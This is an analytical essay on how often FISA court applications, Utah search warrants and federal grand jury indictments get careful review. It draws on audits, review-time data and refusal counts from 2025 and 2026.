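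According to the FBI, the first 14 applications contained about 2,651 factual statements. Reviewers flagged errors in 64 of them, or 2.4 percent, and considered only one error material. At a 2.4 percent error rate, an application with 190 statements will contain four or five errors, so hardly any application will be free of them. Almost none of the applications therefore met the FBI's own standard, even though almost all their statements were accurate.

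The government is right about the paperwork, but its judgments of materiality deserve less confidence because the Justice Department, which filed the applications, also decided which errors were material. FBI field staff initially denied 30 errors that department lawyers later confirmed. One office dismissed an omission as "subjective" before the lawyers found it material. In 34 earlier internal reviews, mostly of other applications, FBI and department lawyers had listed about 390 problems and classed none as material.

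The final audit report does not determine whether all 29 orders rested on probable cause. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports the department's view that no error had affected the court's findings, but says its own auditors did not judge whether any errors were material. The auditors also did not check whether the FBI had omitted relevant facts, a central problem in the Page applications. In May 2020, the department began separately reviewing a sample of applications for material omissions.

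Even if the department was right about all 29 applications, the sample is too small to rule out a serious problem. If the auditors had chosen 29 applications at random and found no invalid orders, as many as 10 percent of all orders could still plausibly have been invalid.

The audit also weakens Clarke's defence of the court, which depends on the government filtering its own requests. Supervisors were supposed to catch factual errors before an application left the FBI. Usually the only evidence that they had reviewed a Woods file was a signature on the form, so the auditors could not tell how thoroughly the supervisors had read it. The government's lawyers may well have stopped legally weak requests, but the FBI's checks missed many factual errors.

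### What a judge can catch

The case of the target who was trying to provoke law enforcement shows why a judge's questions seldom expose factual errors. According to the application, the target had expressed support for an organization, which might reasonably count as evidence. The judge could have asked when or how often this happened, but nothing in the application suggested that the remarks were a provocation. To discover that, she would have needed to read the FBI's document or ask a question that happened to make the agent reread it.

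The detection rate is therefore an average of two rates. Let h be the share of bad applications whose defects are hidden from anyone who reads only the application. If the judge catches a share v of the visible defects and a share u of the hidden ones, her overall detection rate is

s = (1 − h)v + hu

If half of all bad applications have hidden defects and the other half have visible ones, a judge who catches 90 percent of the visible defects and 5 percent of the hidden ones catches 47.5 percent of bad applications. Reading carefully enough to catch every visible defect would raise that figure only to 52.5 percent.

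Walton and Boasberg describe judges asking searching questions, which is evidence about v. The audits are evidence about u, so judges can be careful and errors can still go undetected. But the audits can't measure u, because they covered only approved applications. A request that the government withdrew after a judge's question exposed a false statement would not have been in the sample.

Having a second judge read the application would not help much, because that judge would see the same incomplete facts. Deterrence works poorly on agents who sincerely believe what they have written, and the auditors warned that people close to an investigation are prone to confirmation bias. They recommended that the FBI consider having someone independent verify the Woods file. Defendants in ordinary criminal cases may be able to challenge a search or wiretap later, but targets of this court's orders generally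 have not had that chance.

Two of the government's reforms do address hidden errors. Since July 2021, the agent who knows the case has usually sworn to the application instead of a manager at headquarters. Department lawyers also decided to stop telling field offices in advance which applications they would check. The audit can't show whether these changes worked, because all 29 applications it covered came before them.

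### Outside advocates

Since 2015 the court has had a panel of outside advisers, called amici curiae, who can challenge the government's arguments. The court must appoint one when it thinks an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate, and it may appoint one in other cases. Congress revised these rules in 2024. JURIST's *Controversy and Change* (2024) describes a proposed standard under which the court would generally consult independent experts unless there were strong reasons not to.

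Most applications rely on settled law and name either a new target or one the court has already approved, so they don't trigger the amicus requirement. When the requirement does apply, the prospect of an amicus can lead the government to drop or change its request, as happened three times in 2017.

In December 2019, after the Carter Page review, the court ordered the government to explain how it would make its applications accurate and appointed an amicus to assess the answer. The amicus concluded that the FBI's plan was insufficient and proposed further measures. The government adopted several of them, including a requirement that case agents swear to their own applications.

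That amicus was examining the FBI's whole system for preparing applications. An amicus asked to argue a legal question in a single case is much less likely to find a false statement. Such an amicus can contest the government's reading of the statute, but knows no more than the judge about what the FBI left out unless the court orders the FBI to hand over its files.

### The March 2026 opinion

For surveillance under Section 702, the court approves rules for a year at a time and depends on the government to tell it whether the agencies are following them.

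The collected data include many messages to and from Americans. FBI agents can search for these without a warrant, but they must record a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department audits the searches. In August 2024 department officials learned of an FBI tool that bypassed these controls through a menu for picking out the communications of people in contact with foreign targets. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the department found that choosing a person from the menu amounted to a new search of the raw data. The FBI had not counted these searches or recorded the reasons for them, according to *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by the Brennan Center, which favours a warrant requirement. The FBI deactivated the tool in early 2025.

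On 17 March 2026 the court renewed its approval of the programme for another year. Its opinion is still secret, but the Brennan Center, relying on press reports, says the court found that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the CIA were using similar tools. The American Prospect, citing the New York Times, reported that the court required the agencies to re-engineer the tools to comply with the rules for searching Americans' information.

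Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, described the contents more harshly in a letter to other senators, writing that the opinion "describes serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights (Wyden, 2026). An earlier letter from his office said that the administration had not fixed the problems and was considering an appeal instead. Wyden has also warned of a secret legal interpretation of Section 702. Some reporters confused this interpretation with the March ruling, but Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) says the warning concerns a different opinion.

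The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, summarizes a report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. The board found that the FBI had complied with the latest rules for these searches 98.5 percent of the time. Searches for Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. The board inferred that the new rules were deterring unnecessary searches but worried that they might also be discouraging proper ones.

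The Brennan Center objects that the FBI's totals leave out searches made with the filtering tools. If so, some of the apparent deterrence may be agents switching to uncounted searches. A compliance rate based on logged searches also can't show whether agents followed the rules in unlogged ones. Outsiders can't judge how much these omissions matter without knowing how often agents used the tools.

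The opinion might help answer that question, but the government has missed two dates for releasing it. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for publication by 15 May, and the legal deadline passed on 13 September. A year earlier, ODNI (2025) published the court's March 2025 opinion by 12 September. The new opinion was 72 days overdue when EPIC filed its lawsuit on 24 November, and it was still unpublished on 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

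The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that Section 702 expired automatically on 12 June 2026, but that existing court orders remain valid until their own expiry dates. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027 under the approval the court gave in March 2026. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate order for each target. In 2025 the government had more than a thousand Section 702 targets for every surveillance or search application the court decided.

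Members of both parties want to restore the law before the new Congress takes office in January, possibly through the annual defence bill. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it. Wyden said in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform. He wants agents to get a warrant before they read Americans' communications in the Section 702 data, except in emergencies. That would add a judge's approval where the FBI now approves its own searches, but the judge would probably still have to rely on the FBI's account of the facts.

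## Search warrants and wiretaps in ordinary courts

Judges in ordinary criminal cases approve wiretaps about as readily as the FISA court does. Clarke counted 50,419 wiretap requests by state and federal agencies between 1968 and 2012. Judges approved 99.93 percent of them and refused about 35.

Delayed-notice warrants, which let the police search a place and tell the owner later, have a similar record. Federal judges approved 760 of 763 requests in the year to September 2008, or 99.6 percent. By the year to September 2023, the number of requests had grown to 16,987, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*. Judges denied 73 and changed 33, so the approval rate was still 99.6 percent if the changed ones count as approved.

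In 2015, judges refused none of the 4,148 wiretaps that agencies requested, The Washington Times (2016) reported. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 authorized wiretaps, 873 federal and 862 state, but its summary gives no number of refusals. The total was 24 percent lower than in 2024. Much of the drop came from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had worked through a backlog in 2024.

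Clarke used the older figures to defend the surveillance court but conceded that they can support either side. They may show that officials normally screen applications before submitting them, or that one-sided review is weak everywhere, as critics also say of grand juries.

Similar approval rates can also have different causes. Police who get a warrant on weak evidence risk having what they find excluded at trial, a risk the FBI seldom faces with intelligence surveillance. Wiretaps are also expensive, averaging $92,963 each in 2025 where agencies reported the cost. The expense gives agencies a reason to avoid wiretaps that will produce nothing, but it doesn't discourage unlawful ones that will produce a lot.

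The comparison therefore depends on how ordinary judges handle requests. The best evidence comes from Utah, where a computer system records how long they take.

### The Utah records

The largest study of American search warrants is *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), published in the Harvard Law Review. It covers 33,465 submissions that more than 3,200 officers made to nearly 120 judges through Utah's e-Warrants system between March 2017 and January 2020.

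An officer fills in a template that includes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts that justify the search. The system alerts the judge on call, who opens the document and approves or denies the request. It records, to the second, when the officer submitted the request, when the judge first opened it and when the judge decided. The researchers know of no other state that records when the judge opens the request. Without that time, nobody could tell a long review from a long delay before the judge opened the document.

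As with the surveillance court, the approval rate depends on what one counts.

| What is counted | Approved |
|---|---|
| First submissions, including those the officer withdrew | 90% |
| First submissions that a judge decided | over 93% |
| All warrants after any resubmissions, including those finally withdrawn | 97% |
| All warrants after any resubmissions, leaving out those finally withdrawn | 98% |

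The study's preferred approval rates leave out withdrawn requests, because no judge ruled on them. But in the log, the median time between a judge opening a request and the officer withdrawing it was six and a half minutes. Some officers may have withdrawn requests because the judge contacted them with a doubt. If so, these rates leave out some of the judges' review work.

Officers who are refused a warrant can usually get it approved later. About 10 percent of first submissions failed or were withdrawn, and officers later won approval for roughly 70 percent of those. One officer submitted the same warrant seventeen times. The study can't show how many of the successful resubmissions had better evidence rather than just better wording, because Utah keeps the text of approved requests only.

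Half of all decisions took three minutes or less. The median was 2 minutes 50 seconds for approvals and nearly seven minutes for denials, and judges approved one in ten within about a minute. The paper suggests that approvals are faster because judges expect to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. A judge who denies a request must also write a reason, while an approval needs little more than a click.

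### Comparing time with length

The recorded time is the longest a judge can have spent reading, since it also includes editing the warrant and any interruptions, such as phone calls. To find out whether the judges could have read what they approved, de Figueiredo and colleagues counted the words in each approved affidavit and plotted them against the review time. They added lines for reading speeds of 350, 450, 550 and 650 words a minute. The average adult reads non-fiction at 238 words a minute, and people can scan a page for a particular word at about 600. If a review falls below the 650 line, even a judge reading at that speed could not have finished the affidavit.

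Based on how quickly judges approved warrants, the paper concludes that they skimmed at least half of them or did not read them in full. This is a fair description of the fastest reviews, but the typical review is harder to judge. The median affidavit has 979 words, and reading it in the median approval time requires a speed of about 350 words a minute, which a practised reader can manage.

Judges can also skip some of the text without much harm. Nearly every affidavit contains the same legal formulas and an account of the officer's career, which Utah officers call the "hero statement". The facts of each case, extracted with a language model, came to a median of only 465 words. A judge could read that many words in 2 minutes 50 seconds at well below normal speed and have time to check what the police wanted to seize.

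Even with the same allowance, the fastest approvals left little time for careful review. Judges approved 1,863 warrants within a minute, not counting drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. These affidavits were about as long as the rest, with a median of 1,008 words, but the median review lasted 43 seconds. To finish in that time, a judge would have to read about 1,400 words a minute for the whole text, or about 600 for the facts alone. A judge who read only the facts could have scanned them but hardly weighed them. In one case, a judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time, no-knock search that the officer had justified in nearly 2,700 words.

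The study also found almost no relationship between the length of an affidavit and the time judges took to review it. The correlation was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that time rises in exact step with length. It was no higher when only the facts were counted. De Figueiredo told UConn Today, in *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, that such a weak correlation "suggests they are only doing a perfunctory reading".

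That conclusion may be too strong, because a few judges left documents open for hours, and extreme values like these can hide a relationship that holds for most of the data. With controls for the judge's background, the type of crime, the district and the time of day, each additional 600 words added about a minute of review time. Judges do seem to spend more time on longer documents, but only enough to skim the additional text.

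### Are the short reviews justified?

Judges gave several explanations for the short times. James Blanch, a judge in Salt Lake City, said in The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* that he usually spends five to ten minutes on a request. He and other court officials pointed out that a judge who has already denied a request needs to check only the changes when it is resubmitted, and that officers in a large investigation may repeat the same facts in several affidavits. Many requests are for blood samples from suspected drunk drivers. These requests follow a set form and can't wait because the alcohol is leaving the body.

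The authors tested each explanation by removing the warrants it applied to.

| Approved warrants included | Median review time |
|---|---|
| All | 2 min 50 s |
| Drunk-driving cases only | 1 min 58 s |
| All except drunk-driving cases | 3 min 11 s |
| First submissions only | 2 min 53 s |
| Only those without a near-identical counterpart | 2 min 39 s |

Drunk-driving warrants are quicker, but removing them adds only 21 seconds to the median time, and removing resubmissions adds three. Judges approved affidavits with no close match slightly faster than the rest, although these should need the most attention. Routine work explains some of the quick approvals, but not most of them.

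Another possible defence is that prosecutors have already checked the request. In some Utah districts, officers commonly ask a prosecutor to review an affidavit before they submit it, while in others they do so only sometimes. This filtering could make a high approval rate reasonable, but it does not seem to explain how quickly judges review requests. Among approved warrants, prosecutor review made no statistically significant difference to the time the judge took. When denials and withdrawals were included, judges spent almost two minutes longer on requests that a lawyer had checked, probably because lawyers get involved in the complicated cases.

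The Utah judiciary disputes the study. In a statement to KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants*, 2026), it said that its own data show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. That figure and the study's three minutes can both be correct, because the study reported a median. If a judge spends three minutes on each of nine warrants and leaves a tenth open for 93 minutes, the average is 12 minutes and the median is three.

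The Utah data are skewed in this way. The average for all submissions is almost 23 minutes, but it falls to nine without the seventeen reviews that lasted more than sixty hours. According to the log, one lasted 126 days. An average of 12 minutes is therefore compatible with the study, but it is a poor guide to how long a judge usually spends.

The judiciary's complaint about accuracy could matter more. It said it had pointed out errors in the underlying data almost a year before publication and that the authors chose not to correct them. The statement as KSL quoted it does not identify the errors. The authors describe one possible problem that would undermine their results. Some judges said the software had logged them out in the middle of a review, and if the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded times would be too short. The authors found no sign of this, but admit that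 their version of the data would probably not show it.

Older evidence makes it unlikely that faulty software produced the whole result. In a 1985 study, long before electronic systems, researchers sat in on 84 warrant proceedings and found that the median length was 2 minutes 12 seconds.

### Strict and lenient judges

Judges can be compared with each other without deciding how long a review should take. In the most extreme cases, one judge took nine or ten times as long as a colleague in the same district. About twenty judges had a median review time of two minutes or less, and for a few it was around one minute. Some judges approved nearly every application, while others approved less than 80 percent.

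Differences this large show that not every judge in Utah approves every request. Because most judges refuse at least 4 or 5 percent of requests, the study raises the concern that those who refuse none may be treating review as a formality. Maximo Langer, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, found its concerns persuasive.

Chance may account for some of the perfect records, because the comparison includes judges with as few as 31 decisions. If 5 percent of requests are bad, a judge who decides 31 has a one-in-five chance of never seeing a bad one. Luck is not a plausible explanation for a judge with several hundred decisions.

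The judges may also receive different requests. Several Utah officers said they often held a request back until a more favourable judge came on duty. Lenient judges would then receive weaker requests, which should lower their approval rates, so the real difference in strictness may be larger than those rates suggest. Strict review also does not always stop a bad request, because an officer who expects one judge to refuse can wait for the next.

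### Reading the approved warrants

A short review shows that a judge did not read the whole document, but the warrant may still have been sound. To check whether approved warrants were justified, de Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 of them, chosen at random. The results broadly matched their expectation that most would be justified and a few would not. Several had very thin support or covered too much. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a car's passenger seat and asked for DNA samples from both people in the car, but their affidavit did not explain what the DNA would help to prove.

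The researchers then read forty of the warrants that judges had approved within a minute. In one, approved in 39 seconds, the officer had described a phone in the space meant for a place to search. The judge approved the same wording, so on its face the warrant let the police take anyone's rose gold iPhone in a clear case, without saying whose it was or where to find it. The researchers think the mistake was probably harmless, but anyone who read the warrant carefully would have noticed it.

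This audit of approved requests shows that bad ones got through, but not how many, because the paper describes examples without giving a count. It also doesn't compare the error rates of fast and slow approvals, which would be the most direct test of whether speed does harm. The researchers knew when they read the forty requests that judges had rushed them, and this may have made the researchers readier to find fault.

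Judges could approve many warrants unread and still catch most of the bad ones. If they approved a tenth of all requests unread and judged the rest without error, they would catch 90 percent of the bad requests, assuming these were equally common in both groups. The approval rate can set a tighter limit. Judges turned down a little over 6 percent of the first submissions they decided, so if a fifth of those submissions were bad, the judges caught at most about a third of the bad ones. But nobody has measured the share of bad requests in Utah, and the authors say they have no such baseline.

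Judges who spent more time on warrant applications would catch some defects but not others. In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, broke into Breonna Taylor's home and shot her dead. The judge had reportedly signed five no-knock warrants within twelve minutes, including the one for her home. Such warrants require evidence that the occupants are dangerous or likely to destroy evidence, and a careful reader could have seen that the affidavit offered little or none about Taylor or her boyfriend. Investigators reportedly later found that officers had also lied under oath to get the warrant, which the judge could not have discovered from the affidavit, however long she spent on it.

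### Motions to suppress evidence

Ordinary criminal cases offer a later chance to catch such errors. If the police find evidence and prosecutors bring charges, the defendant can file a motion to suppress, which asks the trial judge to exclude the evidence because the search was unlawful. This judge is usually not the one who approved the warrant, and hears from both sides. A defence lawyer can question the officer and present facts that the affidavit left out, which can expose defects that the first judge could not have seen.

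Utah's court administrator, Rick Schwermer, pointed to these motions as an existing check on hasty approvals, but said they were rare. Several judges he spoke to had never seen one that challenged a warrant, and Blanch had seen two in six years.

The best figures on how often motions to suppress evidence succeed come from a 1983 study, cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties of Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania. Defendants tried to suppress physical evidence in fewer than 5 percent of the cases and succeeded in 0.69 percent, so at least about one in seven of those who tried won.

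The study counted criminal cases rather than warrants, and defendants choose which searches to challenge, so it doesn't show that fewer than 1 percent of warrants are bad. Steve Burton, the president of Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, told The Salt Lake Tribune that lawyers often don't challenge searches because they would have to persuade a judge that a colleague had made a mistake.

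Even when a defendant shows that a warrant was invalid, prosecutors may use the evidence if the police relied on the warrant in good faith, under a rule the Supreme Court adopted in 1984. The first judge's approval therefore protects the evidence even when the approval was a mistake. This weakens the threat of exclusion, which is supposed to make officers careful, because an honest officer may lose nothing by submitting a poor affidavit.

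Searches that find nothing are the largest gap. Prosecutors bring no charges, so there is no trial and no motion, and the people searched have little chance of a hearing. They can sue for damages, but such suits are very rare and judges are immune from them. When the police get someone's records from a phone company or an email provider, that person may never find out. Burton said these cases worried him most, because "it's the innocent who are supposed to be the most protected".

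Judges who sign warrants seldom learn whether the search produced the evidence the officer predicted. Those who spoke to the researchers described no routine way of finding out, so a judge who approves too many requests gets little warning. Most of those interviewed were shocked to hear that any review took less than a minute. The researchers propose random audits in which other judges re-examine a sample of past decisions, with police, prosecutors and defence lawyers taking part. Utah now deletes rejected requests within weeks or months, and would have to keep them for the audits to cover refusals as well as approvals.

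## Grand juries before and after 2025

The Fifth Amendment requires a grand jury to approve a serious federal charge before trial, unless the accused waives that protection. A grand jury is a panel of 16 to 23 people summoned by a court from the local community. According to Pew Research Center's *What to know about federal grand juries*, the panels meet in secret, usually several times a month, and normally hear only the prosecutor and the prosecutor's witnesses. If at least twelve jurors find probable cause that the suspect committed the crime, the panel issues an indictment, which is the formal charge. Otherwise, it refuses by returning "no true bill".

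Prosecutors also act as the jurors' legal advisers and may use hearsay that a trial court would exclude. In fiscal 2024, grand juries indicted almost two people for every hour they sat. That is about half an hour per person, much longer than a typical Utah judge spends on a warrant, but it has to cover the presentation, the witnesses and the vote.

### The official count

From fiscal 2007 to 2016, federal grand juries refused to indict an average of 15 people a year. The government has not published the figure since. The refusal rate for those years depends on which total writers use as the denominator.

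| Year | Refusals | Compared with | One refusal in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 23 | 68,413 criminal cases begun | 3,000 |
| 2010 | 11 | 162,000 proposed indictments (probably matters) | 14,700 |
| 2013 | 5 | 196,969 matters concluded | 39,400 |
| 2014 | 14 | 170,161 matters concluded | 12,200 |
| 2015 | 19 | 163,005 matters concluded | 8,600 |
| 2016 | 6 | 155,615 matters concluded | 25,900 |
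| 2016 | 6 | 69,451 felony defendants | 11,600 |
| 2016 | 6 | 55,233 people indicted or refused | 9,200 |

The 2007 figures come from Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026), and the figures for matters concluded come from *Revenge of the Ham Sandwich* (Hockeimer and Gershel, 2025). Concluded matters can include investigations that prosecutors dropped without asking a grand jury for anything, so these totals make refusals look rarer than they were. *The Grand Jury Strikes Back* (Zelinsky and Reiser, 2025) describes the 162,000 as proposed indictments, but that number is probably also a count of matters, because grand juries indicted only about 56,000 people a year in the mid-2010s.

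ABC News' *DOJ has faced uphill battle securing indictments against some administration opponents* (2026) uses the number of felony defendants as the denominator, which is closer to the number of people whose cases a grand jury decided. The last row counts only those people, by adding the six refusals to Pew's count of people indicted in 2016. On that basis, the approval rate was 99.99 percent.

The official numbers also leave out many refusals. Salky (2026), in *Criminal Case Tracker*, a report for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, explains that the government counted a refusal only when prosecutors reported it as their reason for not bringing charges. It did not count a refusal if a second grand jury approved the indictment or prosecutors filed a misdemeanour charge instead. The surveillance court's old statistics had a similar fault.

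Salky lists 13 cases with a known refusal between January 2025 and January 2026. The old method would have left out at least five of them, because prosecutors went on to charge the same person anyway. Nobody knows how many refusals before 2017 went uncounted for this reason, so comparing the six refusals counted in 2016 with the totals in recent news reports exaggerates the change.

### Prosecutors as the filter

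Defenders of grand juries' record before 2025 say that prosecutors had removed the weak cases before any juror saw them. Federal prosecutors declined 22 to 26 percent of referrals from investigating agencies in fiscal 2020 to 2023. Hockeimer and Gershel (2026), in *Grand Juries*, use these figures to argue that survivor bias explains the near-perfect indictment rate.

Federal prosecutors are supposed to apply a stricter test than grand jurors do. Under the Justice Manual, the Justice Department's handbook, they should bring a case only if the admissible evidence will probably be enough to convict, which requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A case that strong will almost always meet the grand jury's standard of probable cause, so if prosecutors follow the manual, grand juries will rarely have reason to refuse an indictment.

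The declination rate shows that prosecutors turn cases away, but some of those cases may have had ample evidence. The manual also requires a "substantial federal interest", so a prosecutor can decline a provable case that belongs in a state court.

Good screening by prosecutors also does not show that grand juries deterred bad cases, because careful prosecutors may have been afraid only of losing at trial. A grand jury's refusal is a much smaller setback for the government, since the manual lets prosecutors present the same case again if the local U.S. attorney, who heads the district's federal prosecutors, approves. The record could therefore have been almost the same if grand jurors had approved everything.

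Grand juries would have caught only a small share of unwarranted cases even if such cases were rare. If one in a thousand of the people in the 2016 total should not have faced charges, that would be about 55 people, and the six recorded refusals could have spared at most 11 percent of them. Unrecorded refusals would raise this limit somewhat.

In 2025 changes at the Justice Department appear to have weakened prosecutors' screening of cases, while the law on grand juries stayed the same. In February the department told prosecutors to pursue the most serious offence they could readily prove. Hockeimer and Gershel cite reports that it also took away the Public Integrity Section's role in overseeing investigations of elected officials. Many experienced prosecutors resigned or lost their jobs. The following months are therefore a natural experiment on what the jurors contributed, though an imperfect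 one, because the jurors' attitudes may have changed too.

### The refusals

The first reports of repeated refusals came from Los Angeles, after protests against immigration raids in June 2025. Just Security's *Zero Evidence*, a list of failed federal investigations and prosecutions, says that prosecutors there filed at least 38 felony cases and reportedly obtained only seven indictments. Grand juries did not reject all the others, since prosecutors also dropped or reduced charges. Bill Essayli, who ran the office, reportedly overruled senior prosecutors and told staff to ignore the Justice Manual.

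In August the administration sent federal agents and troops into Washington, D.C., and prosecutors under Jeanine Pirro, the U.S. attorney there, brought felony charges against many of the people arrested. By early September grand jurors had refused to indict at least seven times in five cases, according to the Associated Press' *More rebukes for prosecutors*.

The best-known defendant was Sean Dunn, a Justice Department employee who had thrown a sandwich at a border agent. A video spread widely, and Dunn admitted it to the police who caught him, but a grand jury refused to indict him for felony assault. Prosecutors then charged him with a misdemeanour, which does not need a grand jury's approval, and a trial jury acquitted him in November.

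Grand jurors refused three times to indict Sidney Reid for felony assault. She had been filming agents as they took custody of detainees outside a jail, and prosecutors said that in the struggle that followed she pushed an FBI agent's hand against a wall. Prosecutors then filed a misdemeanour charge, and in October a trial jury took less than two hours to acquit her.

The next refusals involved prominent opponents of Donald Trump. In September, a Virginia grand jury approved two charges against James Comey, the former FBI director, but refused a third. In October, another grand jury indicted Letitia James, New York's attorney general, for alleged mortgage fraud. Lindsey Halligan, a former personal lawyer to Trump, obtained both indictments after career prosecutors reportedly found too little evidence. A judge threw out both in November because the government had appointed Halligan unlawfully.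 Prosecutors then tried twice more to indict James, but grand juries refused in Norfolk on 4 December and in Alexandria a week later.

On 10 February 2026 a Washington grand jury declined to indict six Democratic members of Congress. They had made a video telling soldiers they could refuse illegal orders, and Trump had called for their arrest.

Refusals continued in the autumn. On 27 October, grand jurors in Washington rejected charges against Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide who had testified against Trump (Durkin Richer and Tucker, *Grand jury refuses to indict former White House aide Cassidy Hutchinson*, 2026). Three days later, grand jurors in the same city refused to indict a person accused of voting in two places in 2024 (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment*, 2026).

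The totals in news reports have risen partly because people kept finding earlier cases. The defence lawyers' tracker listed 11 refusals in February 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026), and 13 cases in April. It leaves out the six members of Congress because prosecutors never opened a court case against them. Just Security counted at least 18 refusals by July, and CREW, a government ethics group in Washington, gave the same number in September. The two from late October bring the total to at least 20.

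These lists do not all count the same thing. Salky's 13 cases involve 14 defendants. They include at least 16 refusals because prosecutors took Reid's case to a grand jury three times and James's twice.

Twenty refusals barely change the national approval rate. If grand juries kept indicting about 50,000 people a year, as they did in 2024, they approved some 62,500 indictments between August 2025 and October 2026, and the rate was still about 99.97 percent. With 200 refusals, it would have been about 99.7 percent. The change is visible only in the rates for particular offices and kinds of case.

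### How courts began to record refusals

An indictment appears in the court's records even when a judge seals its contents. Refusals to indict are much harder to trace. If charges are already pending, the grand jury's foreperson must report a refusal to a magistrate judge, a junior federal judge who handles the early stages of cases. Under the standard form, the report stays secret unless the court orders otherwise. If no charges are pending, the national rule doesn't require a report.

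Salky compiled his list from scattered mentions. Two of the refusals appear only in an order in another defendant's case. Others became known because a magistrate judge told the defence lawyer about them, or asked a prosecutor in open court why the government was dropping the charges.

He found confirmed refusals to indict in only three of the 94 federal districts. Los Angeles is not among them, despite press reports of refusals there. In one Los Angeles case, a defence lawyer wrote that a prosecutor had admitted a refusal, but the prosecutor denied it in a sworn statement. In another, the government would not say whether it had gone to a grand jury.

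Two courts have since changed their rules. Since 4 May 2026, Chicago's federal court has put notices of grand jury refusals to indict on the public record, with the foreperson's name removed. The Chicago Sun-Times article *Chicago's federal court will begin notifying the public* (2026) reports that the rule applies only when charges are already pending and does not cover earlier refusals.

In Washington, by contrast, no rule required anyone to tell a judge that the grand jury had refused to indict the six lawmakers, because their case had begun in the grand jury. The public learned of the refusal from leaks. On 4 March James Boasberg, chief judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia and a former presiding judge of the surveillance court, ordered that a magistrate judge receive notice of every refusal. Fox News quotes him as citing "the interests of consistency and transparency".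 According to Townhall (2026), the order was to last 120 days while the court considered a permanent rule. The permanent rule that the court proposed would keep the notices under seal and omit the suspect's name.

CREW has asked the committee that drafts the federal criminal rules for a national requirement and for anonymous totals from every district. The courts already count indictments, so a complete count of refusals would be enough to calculate an approval rate. That count would still miss cases that prosecutors withdrew when they sensed the jurors were unconvinced.

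### Weaker cases or different jurors?

Elizabeth Mullin, a public defender in Washington, said that prosecutors were bringing "weak cases" and the grand juries were "seeing through it". If so, the old approval rate mostly reflected prosecutors' screening, and grand juries could have refused bad cases all along. Pirro called a grand jury's refusal to indict a woman accused of threatening to kill Trump "the essence of a politicized jury". If jurors were protesting against the administration, the refusals are little evidence of how earlier juries worked, because the reviewers had changed.

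The best evidence that cases became weaker is how often prosecutors dropped them. Zia Faruqui, a magistrate judge in Washington, had the court's staff count dismissals among cases that prosecutors had begun with a criminal complaint. Over eight weeks in 2025, prosecutors moved to dismiss 20 of 95, or 21 percent. In the previous ten years, they had dismissed fewer than 20 of more than 4,000. Protesting jurors could account for some of the 2025 dismissals, because prosecutors may drop a case after a grand jury refuses to indict. But most of the dismissed cases in Just Security's *Federal Criminal Cases Dismissed in the District of Columbia* (2026) have no publicly reported refusal.

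In Los Angeles, the prosecutors handling some of the protest cases had advised that the evidence fell short of probable cause, and video contradicted the government's account. Prosecutors there dropped at least eight felony charges after immigration officers gave false or misleading testimony.

By March 2026, trial juries had acquitted the defendants in ten of the 13 cases on Salky's list of assaults on immigration agents, whereas about 12 to 17 percent of federal trials normally end in acquittal. A trial jury must be unanimous to acquit, so one or two jurors acting in protest could not have produced these verdicts. Some of the acquittals came from Kentucky, Florida and eastern Washington state, far from the cities where grand juries had refused to indict. However, conviction requires much stronger proof than indictment, so an acquittal does not show that a grand jury should have refused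 to indict.

Prosecutors' second attempts provide a rough form of duplicate review.

| Case | Successive results | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Sidney Reid, assault | Refused, refused, refused | Acquitted of a misdemeanour |
| Letitia James, mortgage fraud | Indicted, refused, refused | First indictment dismissed, government appealed |
| Wilson, gun possession | Refused, indicted | Case dismissed in April 2026 |
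| Kevontae Stewart, gun possession | Refused, indicted by a local grand jury | Chief judge allowed the indictment |
| Six protesters near Chicago, conspiracy | Refused, stopped early, indicted | All charges dismissed |

Grand jurors' three refusals to indict Reid are hard to blame on a few activists. About 20 jurors attend an average session, so at least nine must withhold their votes to block an indictment. If each juror independently had a 30 percent chance of doing so, the probability of one refusal would be about 11 percent, and of three in a row about 0.1 percent. If each had a 50 percent chance, the probability of three in a row would be 42 percent. These figures are rough because jurors influence each other, but they suggest that reluctance to indict Reid was widespread. They don't show whether the jurors doubted the evidence or disapproved of the prosecution.

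Hockeimer and Gershel argue that the refusals to indict James weren't merely a local revolt, because they came from two Virginia cities. That argument is limited, since Norfolk and Alexandria also vote heavily Democratic. The gun cases are better evidence against a blanket protest. Federal grand juries in Washington refused to indict Wilson and Stewart, but in each case a second panel from the same city then approved the charge. Washington's residents were evidently still willing to indict some people arrested during the crackdown.

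However, prosecutors chose which cases to present again and could improve their presentation each time. Stewart's second grand jury belonged to the city's own court system. Faruqui called this an "end run" around the federal panel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Rebukes Prosecutors For ‘Unseemly’ Grand Jury Maneuver* (2025), and refused to accept the indictment. Boasberg reversed him in an opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, because a local statute permitted the move.

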